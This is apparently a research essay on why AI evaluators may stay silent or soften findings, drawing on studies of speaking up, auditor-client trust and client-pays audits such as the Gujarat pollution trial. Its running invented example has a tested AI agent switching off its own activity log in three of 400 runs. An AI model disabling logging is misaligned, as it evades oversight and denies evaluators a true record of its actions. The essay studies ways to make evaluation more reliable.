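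A manager who ignores one warning also makes the next one less likely. Suppose the tester's original estimate was 40% because two of the five concerns she had raised with this developer led to a change. The developer then ignores her next three, so her estimate falls to two in eight, or 25%. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the left side of the inequality is now 29 and the right side is 30, so she keeps her ninth concern to herself. Her estimate then stays at 25%, because she can't find out whether the developer has started to listen without raising more concerns. Colleagues who watched this happen may lower their own estimates without having raised any concerns themselves.

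False alarms can have the same effect. Sarens and Nuijten describe an earlier experiment in which an auditor's credibility influenced whether students playing the manager heeded a warning. Credibility depended partly on whether the auditor had a reputation for raising false alarms. Evaluators therefore have a respectable reason to hold back early results, which often rest on weak evidence. If they were wrong, the developer would be less likely to believe their next warning.

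### What software and AI practitioners do with their concerns

Researchers have little direct evidence from AI companies, partly because staff sign non-disclosure agreements. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports that AI practitioners in relevant jobs often declined interviews for this reason, which left only 12 participants. Studies of software engineers in general are larger.

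*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and on interviews with 21 of them. One engineer's experiences show how much the response to a concern depends on who hears it. He once reported a problem with simulations of construction cranes. Everyone was nervous about the simulations after several high-profile crane accidents, so his company investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry error. On another job, he warned that rounding off the locations of properties would wrongly deny some people insurance. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. He said that he then tried not to get too involved in most new jobs, so that it would be easier to leave. This is one person's account, but it fits what the model predicts for someone who has learned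 to expect a low p and a high q.

The two warnings also differed in what the company would have had to do about them. A company usually wants to fix a bug, but Widder and colleagues found that concerns about a whole product or business were much harder to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender thought objecting was pointless because it would in effect mean asking the founders to close the company. By the same reasoning, an evaluator should find it easier to report a faulty filter than to argue against releasing a model at all.

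Some engineers found it easier to act on concerns because they had savings or no dependants. One described how immigrants on work visas who lose their jobs may have to find another quickly or leave the country. Contractors felt pressure to please clients who might hire them again. The aid sector, like AI evaluation, is small, and a director cited its size when telling an interviewee who had raised a concern that his career there was more or less over.

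Some respondents said that a friendly boss made it harder to raise a concern, and one found it easier to object when he worked remotely and felt less connected to his manager. This seems to conflict with Edmondson's findings, but people on a friendly team may still not feel safe reporting bad news. If they like their boss and nobody ever disagrees with him, the first objection may feel like a betrayal.

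Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study can't show how common silence is. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 217 software practitioners through a paid research platform. Of these, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues, most often about privacy. Among those who saw issues and answered the question, 19% rarely or never told more senior colleagues what they thought, and 27% said that doing so rarely or never influenced the product. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the 85% in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, which can include people who usually speak up but remember one occasion when they didn't.

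Olson and colleagues also found that people who spoke up more often tended to report more influence on the product, with a correlation of 0.585 (where 1 is a perfect match). That fits the idea that people speak up when they expect results. Persistent people could also get more results, or people with more power could both speak up more and get their way.

More recent work suggests that many developers go along with tasks that trouble them. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo. Over half had felt regret about the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. The researchers thought resisting such tasks could limit a developer's career. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company,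 told IT Brew that very high pay also leads people to overlook a lot. The survey asked about accepting work rather than reporting problems, so it is only indirect evidence about why people stay silent.

People's sense of duty may also wear out. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of AI professionals, describes emotional and moral fatigue among those who keep raising fairness concerns in organisations focused on rapid development. But duty and doubt can coexist for a long time. Beri (2026) examined 30 whistleblower cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80% of the cases, and all of the whistleblowers eventually spoke.

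Staff at AI developers have further reasons to be careful about what they tell outsiders. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that they may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements or creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. Staff may also gain as a group if the model ships or the company's value rises, and earlier research found that people are more dishonest in groups when the rewards are shared. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. These are sensible ways to lower q, but the case for them at AI companies still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

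### Concerns that never form and judgements that soften

The explanations so far apply to people who know there is something to report. Often people don't know, so they aren't keeping silent in the strict sense. Researchers observing AI projects for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, and the data scientist immediately answered that there were none. (RAI stands for "responsible AI".) People in that organisation tended to associate such concerns with race and gender, so on projects that involved neither, they overlooked privacy and safety. Similarly, *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

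A tester can also notice a problem and then persuade herself that it isn't real. Dibble studied video recordings of people giving a friend or a stranger a test score, and found that they questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. Some may have done so out of kindness, but others may have come to doubt the test because they disliked the result. An evaluator could come to doubt an unwelcome finding for the same reason, particularly if the developer is paying. The tester in the invented case might sincerely conclude that the three runs meant nothing.

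Neither protection from retaliation nor an anonymous survey would bring this to light, because she believes she has nothing to report, though a survey might reveal what a colleague had deliberately kept quiet about. Setting the danger threshold before the test, as UK AISI hopes to do eventually, would probably help more. The evaluator could also give the three transcripts to a second reader who knows neither the developer's name nor the launch date.

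## How trust affects what evaluators say

Suppose the tester asks one of the developer's engineers about the three runs in which the agent switched off its log. They have worked together on four earlier models, and he has always answered her questions promptly. He says the logging program sometimes makes tasks crash, so the agent was probably just clearing a fault. Her trust in him made it easy to ask, but it may also lead her to accept his answer without checking it.

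Researchers who study financial audits have long argued about which of these effects is stronger. Like an AI evaluator, a financial auditor depends on a company's staff for information, often sees the same people repeatedly, and sometimes has to tell them something they don't want to hear.

### Two kinds of trust, in two directions

Relational trust is the belief that the other party means well and will deal fairly, while task-based trust is the belief that the other party can do the job. The tester could have one without the other. She might think the engineer is honest but doesn't understand the logging program, or that he understands it but would mislead her to protect the launch.

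Audit researchers use the terms "goodwill trust" and "competence trust", which match these only roughly. Kerler (2005), in *The Effects of Auditors' Trust in Client Management on Auditors' Judgments*, defined goodwill trust as trust in managers' intentions to keep to agreements, and competence trust as trust in their ability to do so. He measured goodwill trust by asking auditors how far they agreed with five statements, including that the managers were thoroughly dependable, would do everything possible to help, and were like the auditor's friends. The answers reflect liking and reliability as well as good intentions, and a manager can be unreliable because he is bad at his job.

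Critics doubt that common surveys separate the two kinds of trust. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, examined a similar pair from management research. "Cognition-based" trust is based on judgements of someone's reliability and competence, and "affect-based" trust on an emotional bond of mutual care. They cite an analysis of many studies of teams in which the two had a correlation of 0.76, so scores on one account for about 58% of the variation in the other. They also point out that the questions about affect-based trust mostly measure beliefs about a relationship and barely cover feelings. People may judge ability and good intentions together, or the questions may be too alike to tell them apart. Either way, a survey in which one kind of trust matters and the other doesn't is weak evidence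 that the two kinds differ.

Experiments can separate the two kinds of trust better, because the researcher can vary one and hold the other steady. In one of Kerler's experiments, every auditor read that the managers were highly competent, but only some also read that they were pleasant to work with. The two groups rated the managers' competence almost identically, at 5.95 and 5.91 out of seven.

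An evaluator's trust in a developer affects how suspicious she is and whether she fears retaliation, while the developer's trust in her affects how much its staff tell her and whether its managers believe her warnings. Regulators and customers also need to trust the evaluator. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* addresses this need and recommends standards for skills, public registers of members and disciplinary procedures. These measures might make developers more willing to believe an evaluator, but they would do little to stop an evaluator from trusting a developer too much.

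### The two predictions

On one view, trust makes evaluators feel safer reporting unwelcome findings. In the reporting model described earlier, an evaluator who believes the developer is fair will think retaliation less likely. On the opposing view, which audit researchers call the "trust threat", a trusting evaluator checks less, accepts explanations more readily and wants to help the developer get what it wants.

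Both views could be right, because one concerns which results a tester pursues and the other concerns which she reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten odd test results deserve attention. If the tester distrusts the developer, she pursues eight but dares to report only half of those, so the developer hears of four. If she trusts the developer, she accepts an innocent explanation for five and reports 90% of the rest, so the developer hears of 4.5 on average, slightly more than without trust. But if she accepted innocent explanations for six, the developer would hear of only 3.6, fewer than without trust.

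The balance therefore depends on the size of each effect. The audit studies mostly measure one step at a time, which is partly why they seem to disagree.

### Whether trust makes auditors less suspicious

Kerler gave 89 professional auditors, with an average of 14 years' experience, a case about a fictional furniture manufacturer. In one version, the managers had been respectful during the previous year's audit, had often eaten lunch with the auditor, and had made a correction to the accounts without hesitation. In the other, they had been hostile, had never invited the auditor to lunch, and had refused to make the correction. The correction was too small to matter, and the company's accounts passed the audit in both versions. The auditors then rated how much they trusted the managers and how likely fraud was.

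Auditors who had read about pleasant managers trusted them much more. Which version an auditor had read explained over half of the variation in trust. Auditors who trusted the managers more also saw less risk of fraud, with a correlation of −0.55.

It is hard to say whether they were wrong to do so. The manager in the case refused a fair correction, which is some evidence about his honesty, and also ate alone, which is not. The auditors may have been responding sensibly to the refusal or less sensibly to the lunches. Kerler allowed that managers might be able to make an auditor more lenient simply by being friendly, or that auditors might be making proper use of what they know about someone's character.

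A later analysis of the same 89 auditors makes the softening-up interpretation less likely. Trust affected the fraud ratings of auditors who had read about the hostile managers, but not of those who had read about the pleasant ones. Kerler had left this comparison out of his original analysis because the version auditors read and their trust scores overlapped too much to separate their effects. A bad experience may make distrustful auditors more alert, but the later analysis gives no clear sign that a good experience makes trusting auditors careless.

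*Exploring Trust and the Auditor-Client Relationship* (Rennie, Kopp and Lemon, 2006) describes a more worrying result, from a 2002 experiment by King in which some students played auditors and others played managers. The "auditors" chose less rigorous audits when the "managers" had cooperated with them earlier. This is direct evidence of people checking less, though they were students with no professional duty. The effect disappeared when the "auditors" were under pressure to follow a group's norms, so an evaluator's colleagues may influence her as much as her own feelings about a developer.

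The best evidence against the trust threat comes from real working relationships. *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients* (Aschauer, Fink and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 233 pairs in Germany, each made up of an auditor and the chief executive or chief financial officer of a company they audited. The auditors reported how far they trusted the managers' good intentions and integrity. The managers rated the auditors' professional scepticism, roughly the habit of holding off a conclusion until the evidence is good enough. The more an auditor trusted a manager, the more sceptical the manager rated the auditor.

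Asking both auditors and managers is a strength, because one person's mood can't affect both answers. But the managers could judge only how sceptical their auditors seemed, and a manager who gets on well with an auditor may rate her highly on every professional quality, including scepticism. Nobody checked whether the trusting auditors found or reported more problems. Aschauer and colleagues concluded that rules that keep auditors and clients at a distance would not make auditors more sceptical. The Institute of German Auditors, whose members have an interest in that conclusion, supported the research.

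Much of the conflict between these studies probably comes from differing definitions of scepticism. Some researchers define it as presuming some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise. That is close to the opposite of trust, so more trust almost automatically means less scepticism. Aschauer and colleagues used a neutral definition that covers a questioning mind, suspended judgement and a search for knowledge, all of which an auditor can have while liking the person she is checking.

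Kerler's fraud rating is closer to the first definition, because it in effect measures whether auditors think the managers would lie. Trust could make an auditor less likely to expect lies without changing her habit of checking. That would reconcile his main result with the German one. It is only partly reassuring, because Aschauer and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors' judgements were linked more strongly to presumed dishonesty than to neutral scepticism.

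### Whether trust makes auditors give way

An auditor who has found a problem can still give way when the client disputes it. *Competence trust, goodwill trust and negotiation power in auditor-client relationships* (Maresch, Aschauer and Fink, 2019) describes two experiments, one with 149 auditors and the other with 116 chief financial officers. Participants considered a disagreement about whether some debts missing from a company's accounts were large enough to matter, and said how likely they were to stand firm. Auditors said they were less likely to do so if they thought the financial officer was highly competent, and financial officers responded similarly to auditors they thought were competent. Goodwill trust appeared to make no difference to either group.

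AI evaluators often face a similar disagreement. For example, a tester and an engineer might agree that an agent switched off its log three times in 400 runs, but disagree about whether three times is enough to matter.

Another of Kerler's experiments points to goodwill trust instead. He gave 68 auditors a case about a satellite company that wanted to record a contract's revenue evenly over 12 months, although the customer had so far used less of the service than an even split implied. This would add over $24 million to the year's revenue compared with counting actual use, and no accounting rule clearly settled the matter. Some auditors read that the managers had been pleasant the year before, and others that they had been difficult.

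Auditors who trusted the managers more were more committed to building a justifiable case for the company's method (standardised strength 0.38), and those with more of this commitment found the method more acceptable (0.55). Multiplied together, these figures imply a modest effect: an auditor whose trust was one standard deviation higher would rate the method about a fifth of a standard deviation more acceptable. Kerler also varied whether the client brought in 40% or 2% of the local office's revenue. This had no detectable effect, perhaps because auditors had become wary of the issue after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

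The two sets of results are closer than they look. Kerler found an indirect link between trust and accepting the method, through commitment, but no significant direct link. Maresch and colleagues asked only about the final position, so they could easily have missed a weak indirect effect. The tasks also differed, and an auditor inclined to help a client has more room to do so when no rule settles the answer. If participants' ratings of competence and goodwill overlapped as heavily as the measures that Legood and colleagues criticise, a statistical model could also attribute an effect of both to competence alone.

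Kerler's indirect effect also has weaknesses. He gave auditors the goal of defending the company's method, which they might not have adopted by themselves. They seem to have rated the method before answering questions about the goal, so some may have said they were committed to defending the method because they already thought it was fine.

Auditors may also give way to managers they don't particularly trust, because they see helping the client as part of their job. In an experiment reported in *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness* (2022), auditors who had provided better service were less willing to challenge management's preferred accounting, at least when the service was presented as a sign of commitment. An evaluator that thinks of itself as a developer's "constructive partner", in UK AISI's phrase, might be similarly reluctant to challenge a developer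 it had only just met.

### What people tell someone who distrusts them

Evaluators can report only what they learn, and much of that comes from the developer's staff. If the staff think an evaluator is trying to catch them doing something wrong, they may tell her less.

*The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, by Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), describes a cycle of distrust between project teams and auditors. The researchers studied nine computer projects in one US state's government agencies through 118 interviews with 95 people, including managers, programmers, users and contractors. A state oversight board audited the projects and could cut off a project's money by withdrawing its certification. Some project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and of no use to them, so they began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence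 and increased their scrutiny, which gave the teams more reason to be defensive.

Keil and colleagues concluded that closer scrutiny can lead to more misreporting. Their interviews make this plausible but can't show that auditing made things worse overall, because all nine projects were under audit and the cycle appeared in only some of them. Misreporting may be just as common on projects without auditors. An earlier simulation that the paper cites, based partly on a survey of 56 project managers, estimated that status reports on risky computer projects are biased 60% of the time, and twice as often towards good news as towards bad.

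The interviews also can't separate the effects of the auditors' attitude from those of their power. A team has a reason to hide problems from anyone who can end its funding, even someone friendly. To find out whether distrust has its own effect, a researcher would have to compare auditors who have the same powers but different attitudes.

Wilson, McNellis and Latham (2018), in *Audit firm tenure, auditor familiarity, and trust*, studied a similar question by varying how well a company's employee knew the auditors. They asked people recruited online about a junior employee who overhears two colleagues planning to ship goods that a customer hasn't ordered, so that the company can meet earnings forecasts for the quarter. On average, participants put the chance that the employee would tell the outside auditors at 59% when the auditors had interviewed the employee in the two previous audits, and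 at 48% when they were strangers. Participants also thought the employee would trust the familiar auditors more, at 78 out of 100 compared with 42. How long the audit firm had worked for the company made no significant difference to the estimated chance of reporting.

The participants, who earned 75 cents each, were guessing what a fictional employee would do, and only 29% of those recruited had ever dealt with an auditor at work. The researchers also dropped participants who misremembered the case, which left 164 of 235. But the result fits what Keil and colleagues heard from people on the other side of the audit. People seem to tell an auditor more when they know her personally, and which firm she works for seems to matter less.

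*Asymmetric Trust, Power and Communication Quality in Dyads*, which drew on 218 pairs, found that mutual trust between real auditors and clients also goes with better communication. The study started from the hypotheses that one-sided trust makes communication worse and that trust is more likely to be one-sided when one party has more power. Both hypotheses are plausible for a small evaluator and a very large developer.

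### Long acquaintance

Rennie and colleagues asked auditors about real disagreements they had had with a client's manager. Auditors who had known the manager longer trusted them more, and those who had disagreed with them more often trusted them less. Managers who were open and showed concern during the disagreement kept more of the auditor's trust. So a developer can dispute an evaluator's findings without necessarily losing her trust, provided it argues openly.

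The study treated trust as the outcome and did not test whether auditors who trusted their clients reported fewer problems. The auditors said they had ways to stop trust from weakening their scepticism, but people are poor judges of whether such precautions work. The link between trust and the length of the relationship also does not prove that familiarity creates trust, since auditors and clients who distrust each other are more likely to stop working together.

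Wilson and colleagues summarise several studies of how an auditor's length of service relates to "going-concern" opinions, which warn that a company may not survive and are among the findings clients least welcome. Geiger and Raghunandan studied companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998, and found that auditors had more often failed to give a warning in the early years of the relationship. Jackson and colleagues also found that audit firms became more willing to give such warnings the longer they had served. But Carey and Simnett studied the individual partners in charge of audits, and found that long-serving partners were less likely to warn about companies in distress.

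Long service may help in some studies and do harm in others because the firm builds up knowledge of the client in its files and staff, while the partner grows attached to the people. This is a guess, since the studies used different samples. The benefit could also come first and the harm later. Brooks and colleagues, in another study that Wilson and colleagues summarise, found that audit quality rose in the early years as auditors learned about the client, then fell as they bonded with it. On average, the decline began after 12 to 16 years.

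Long service can also give an auditor's warnings more weight. Large companies have an audit committee, a group of board members who oversee the audit and may have to take sides when the auditor and management disagree. *Does Audit Firm Tenure Matter to Audit Committee Members?* (2018) reports an experiment in which 118 audit committee members supported the auditor more in a dispute when the audit firm had served the company for a long time. An evaluator whose manager won't listen, as in the deaf effect, would benefit from similar credibility with the developer's board.

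### Which results carry over to AI evaluators

No participant in these studies was an AI evaluator. Financial auditors have detailed standards, professional examinations and a legal role that most AI evaluators lack. How well a result applies to AI evaluators depends on whether its cause is also present in their work.

The tendency to defer to competent people probably carries over best to AI evaluation. A developer's engineers know far more about a new model than an outsider who has had it for eight days, so an evaluator has good reason to trust their ability. She should often defer to them, because many strange results really are caused by faults in the test set-up. The danger is that she accepts an explanation she could have checked. If an engineer says the logging program crashes tasks, she can ask for the crash records, or repair the program and run the three tasks again. If the agent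 still switches off the log, the engineer's explanation is wrong. METR did something similar when it asked for the details of Anthropic's staff survey.

The same result shows that the financial officers also gave way to auditors they thought were competent. A developer may likewise resist a finding less if it respects the evaluator's technical skill, so evaluators have a reason to spend money on expertise even when they could manage with standard tests.

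Relational trust may matter more in AI evaluation than in auditing. Kerler based his satellite experiment on a theory that personal ties distort an auditor's decisions only when the right answer is open to judgement. Accounting rules settle many questions, but AI evaluators have few agreed thresholds, so an evaluator who wants to be fair to people she likes can nearly always find a defensible reason to be lenient.

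The findings about length of service are harder to apply to AI evaluators, because none has worked with a developer for 12 years. Audits are usually annual, so 12 years means about 12 audits. An evaluator that tests four releases a year for one developer would reach that number in three years. If attachment depends on the number of encounters rather than years of shared history, some evaluators could soon be in the range where audit quality began to fall. Evaluators' knowledge also goes out of date faster than auditors', because the model they learned about last year may no longer be in use.

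Each relationship matters more because the field is small. An evaluator with access to five developers would lose a fifth of its access by falling out with one, whereas an audit partner with 50 clients would lose only a fiftieth of them. People in a small field also hear how others behave. If an evaluator criticises every developer by the same standard, none of them may take it personally. Others may also be reluctant to work with a developer that punishes an honest evaluator.

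The cycle of distrust could also occur at AI companies, perhaps in a different form. The state agencies had to answer the oversight board, so a defensive team could only slant its answers. A developer that feels unfairly treated can offer less access or send every question through its lawyers. The evaluator may then suspect that the developer is hiding something and ask for more, which would confirm the developer's sense that it is being treated unfairly. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing a standard list of requests and using it with every developer, so that a request for transcripts doesn't suggest suspicion of a particular company.

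According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?*, auditing researchers have suggested tempering auditors' trust by reminding them how it could hurt them, for example through a bad report from an inspector. This would work on evaluators only if someone inspects their work.

An evaluator could divide the job between two people without needing an inspector. One could get to know the developer's engineers and collect the evidence, and a colleague who has never met them could decide what it means. The first would have the benefit of familiarity that Wilson and colleagues found, while the second would have no friendship to protect. The second might misread a result for lack of context, so the two would need to talk, and the first person's account of the engineers' explanations would convey some of her goodwill toward them. A very small evaluator may not have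 two people to spare.

Researchers could test much of this directly and cheaply. They could give working AI evaluators the same set of transcripts, including the three in which the agent disables its log, along with different accounts of the developer. The accounts would describe its engineers as either friendly or hostile on earlier projects and, independently, as either excellent or often wrong. Researchers could then measure how both kinds of trust affect working evaluators by comparing how many in each group flag the three runs and how strongly they word the finding.

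## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A tester can keep her distance from a developer's engineers and still work for an organisation that depends on the developer's fees. Financial auditors, credit-rating agencies and many factory inspectors are in the same position. Under this arrangement, called client-pays, the party being checked chooses and pays the checker. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market for outside audits that worked differently.

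### How client-pays can change a report

The most obvious problem is that the evaluator hopes for repeat business. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator tests each of a developer's releases for a fixed fee and has a 90% chance of keeping the work each time. On average it can expect nine more contracts (0.9 divided by 0.1). It then reports that the agent switched off its log. This annoys the developer and cuts the chance of the next renewal to 70%. If the chance returns to 90% for later renewals, the evaluator can expect seven more contracts. Reporting the finding therefore loses it two contracts on average, although its fee for the current one was never in doubt.

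The evaluator's real loss is the profit on those two contracts, so an evaluator that charges only its costs has less to fear than one that charges a market rate. But an evaluator that charges only its costs may still have to pay staff who have no work.

Developers can also shop for a lenient evaluator, which can distort the results even if no evaluator softens a report. For example, five of ten honest evaluators might think that three runs in 400 are worth raising. If developers replace those five with newcomers, half of whom would also raise the runs, then on average only 2.5 of the ten would now raise them. After another round of replacements, only 1.25 would. This can happen even if developers aren't seeking leniency and drop evaluators because they seem alarmist or slow.

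Payment may also change what the evaluator believes. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the theory is right, urging evaluators to be honest will achieve little, because they already believe they are being honest.

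### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of an alternative to having the client pay the auditor comes from Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered many heavily polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant that Duflo and colleagues studied had to hire a private audit firm, which measured the plant's air and water pollution on three visits and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

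The court had included safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. The system still worked badly. Plants that reported a price said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

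Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. At these plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and the plant had to accept it. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit. Engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat tests are called back-checks.

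In the second year, the researchers began to pay auditors for accuracy. To measure it, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, and divided it by the pollutant's standard deviation so that they could average across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

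The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent back-checkers to some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there. The auditors seem to have favoured numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

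Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still misreported some results, placing 39% of smoke readings just under the limit, where only 14% of back-checks fell. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. That is a substantial difference, because one standard deviation for a common measure of organic waste in water was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between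 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The reductions came mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator rarely punished small violations severely, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to care whether the auditor told the truth. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

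### Why the trial can't say which change mattered

The new system combined random assignment, central pay and back-checks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also gave plausible but untested reasons why some parts would not work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could go on picking lenient ones. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment would fail if the fee was too low to cover the tests, and without back-checks auditors could keep a higher fee without doing the tests.

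In the trial, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But everyone under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, and the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, which could explain some of the jump. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors working under the old system became more accurate soon after a back-checker visited one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

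A government or industry body that copied only the central pool would therefore be relying on something nobody has tested by itself. Even the whole package might work less well for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. Another team can check whether a pollution reading is right by using the same equipment a few days later. A second AI evaluator could rerun the 400 tasks and count how often the agent switches off its log, but would still have to judge whether three times is enough to matter. Gujarat's auditors also seem to have made up many of their numbers, and nothing public suggests that AI evaluators do this. An AI evaluator that wanted to please a developer could choose gentler wording or leave an awkward question untested, and a back-check would be less likely to catch either of these than a made-up number.

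### Bias under a fixed fee

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that cast doubt on the idea that client-pays is a problem only because checkers want more money. If that were the only reason, paying them the same fee whatever they find should help a lot.

In a first experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five difficult cases in which the accounting rules did not settle the answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that a potential investor in the company had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. No real client or money was involved, so merely imagining who had hired them seems to have affected the auditors' decisions.

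These auditors had reason to guard against bias. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The effect might be larger with a real client. However, the evidence for it is only moderately strong, and the two groups did not differ significantly in what they said the right figures would be.

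The second experiment varied the pay. Its 112 participants, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser for each. Advisers first gave their client a valuation of the company. They then made an estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Advisers gained nothing by favouring their client at this point, but sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

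Some advisers received a fixed $9. Others earned more if their client got a better price, or could earn up to $10 from future business with the client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on how far the private estimates favoured the client. Advisers with a fixed fee were biased too, and advisers in general didn't realise how biased they were. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

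In the third experiment, every adviser received the fixed $9, but they differed in how well they knew their clients. The bias appeared again. Advisers who never met their client seemed less biased, but the difference could easily have been chance. The advisers were also overconfident: 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

Pay may still matter. Only 56 people played advisers in the second experiment, spread over six combinations of role and pay, so Moore and colleagues could have missed a fairly large effect of pay. The advisers had also begun by helping one side in a negotiation, which an evaluator is not supposed to do. The bias is most likely to carry over to evaluators that both help a developer and judge it, for instance by advising on a safeguard and later testing whether it works. A fixed fee probably isn't enough to prevent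 bias in those evaluators.

### How much payment changes real reports

Records of real ratings and inspections give a better idea of the size of the effect. A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The rating agency Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies issuing the bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

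While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. In the published paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. This pattern is consistent with S&P favoring its most valuable clients and those that most needed higher ratings.

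But a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, and the comparison here was with another agency that issuers paid. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults once issuers paid them, and it interprets the higher ratings as better informed. The fees may have paid for more analysis, or issuers may have told an agency more once they were its clients. An agency could learn more about its clients and still give the best-paying ones the benefit of the doubt. A developer might similarly show more to an evaluator it has hired.

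Charging investors for ratings, instead of bond issuers, can shift the bias in favour of investors. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. The upgrades benefit investors who want those yields, because regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings.

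Factory inspections provide a much larger sample. Many global brands require their suppliers to meet rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and inspection companies check whether they do. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections that one company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did (about 5.9 per inspection instead of 6.5).

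The study compared inspections of the same factory, so fixed differences between good and bad factories can't explain the result. The brand nearly always decided who would pay. Factories may have picked their own inspectors in some of the 751 inspections that followed an outside body's procedures, but those 751 were under 5% of the total. The 8% difference is therefore probably due more to who paid than to factories shopping around for inspectors. Unlike in Gujarat, though, nobody repeated the inspections to find out how many violations there really were.

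An 8% drop in reported violations is small compared with what happened in Gujarat, where clients also paid their auditors, but the price was too low for honest work and the regulator barely looked at the reports. The inspection company had to satisfy brands, which presumably wanted to know about problems. However, counting violations gives a missing first-aid kit the same weight as a locked fire exit. If inspectors mostly left out violations that would have made the factory lose its contract, an 8% drop would be serious.

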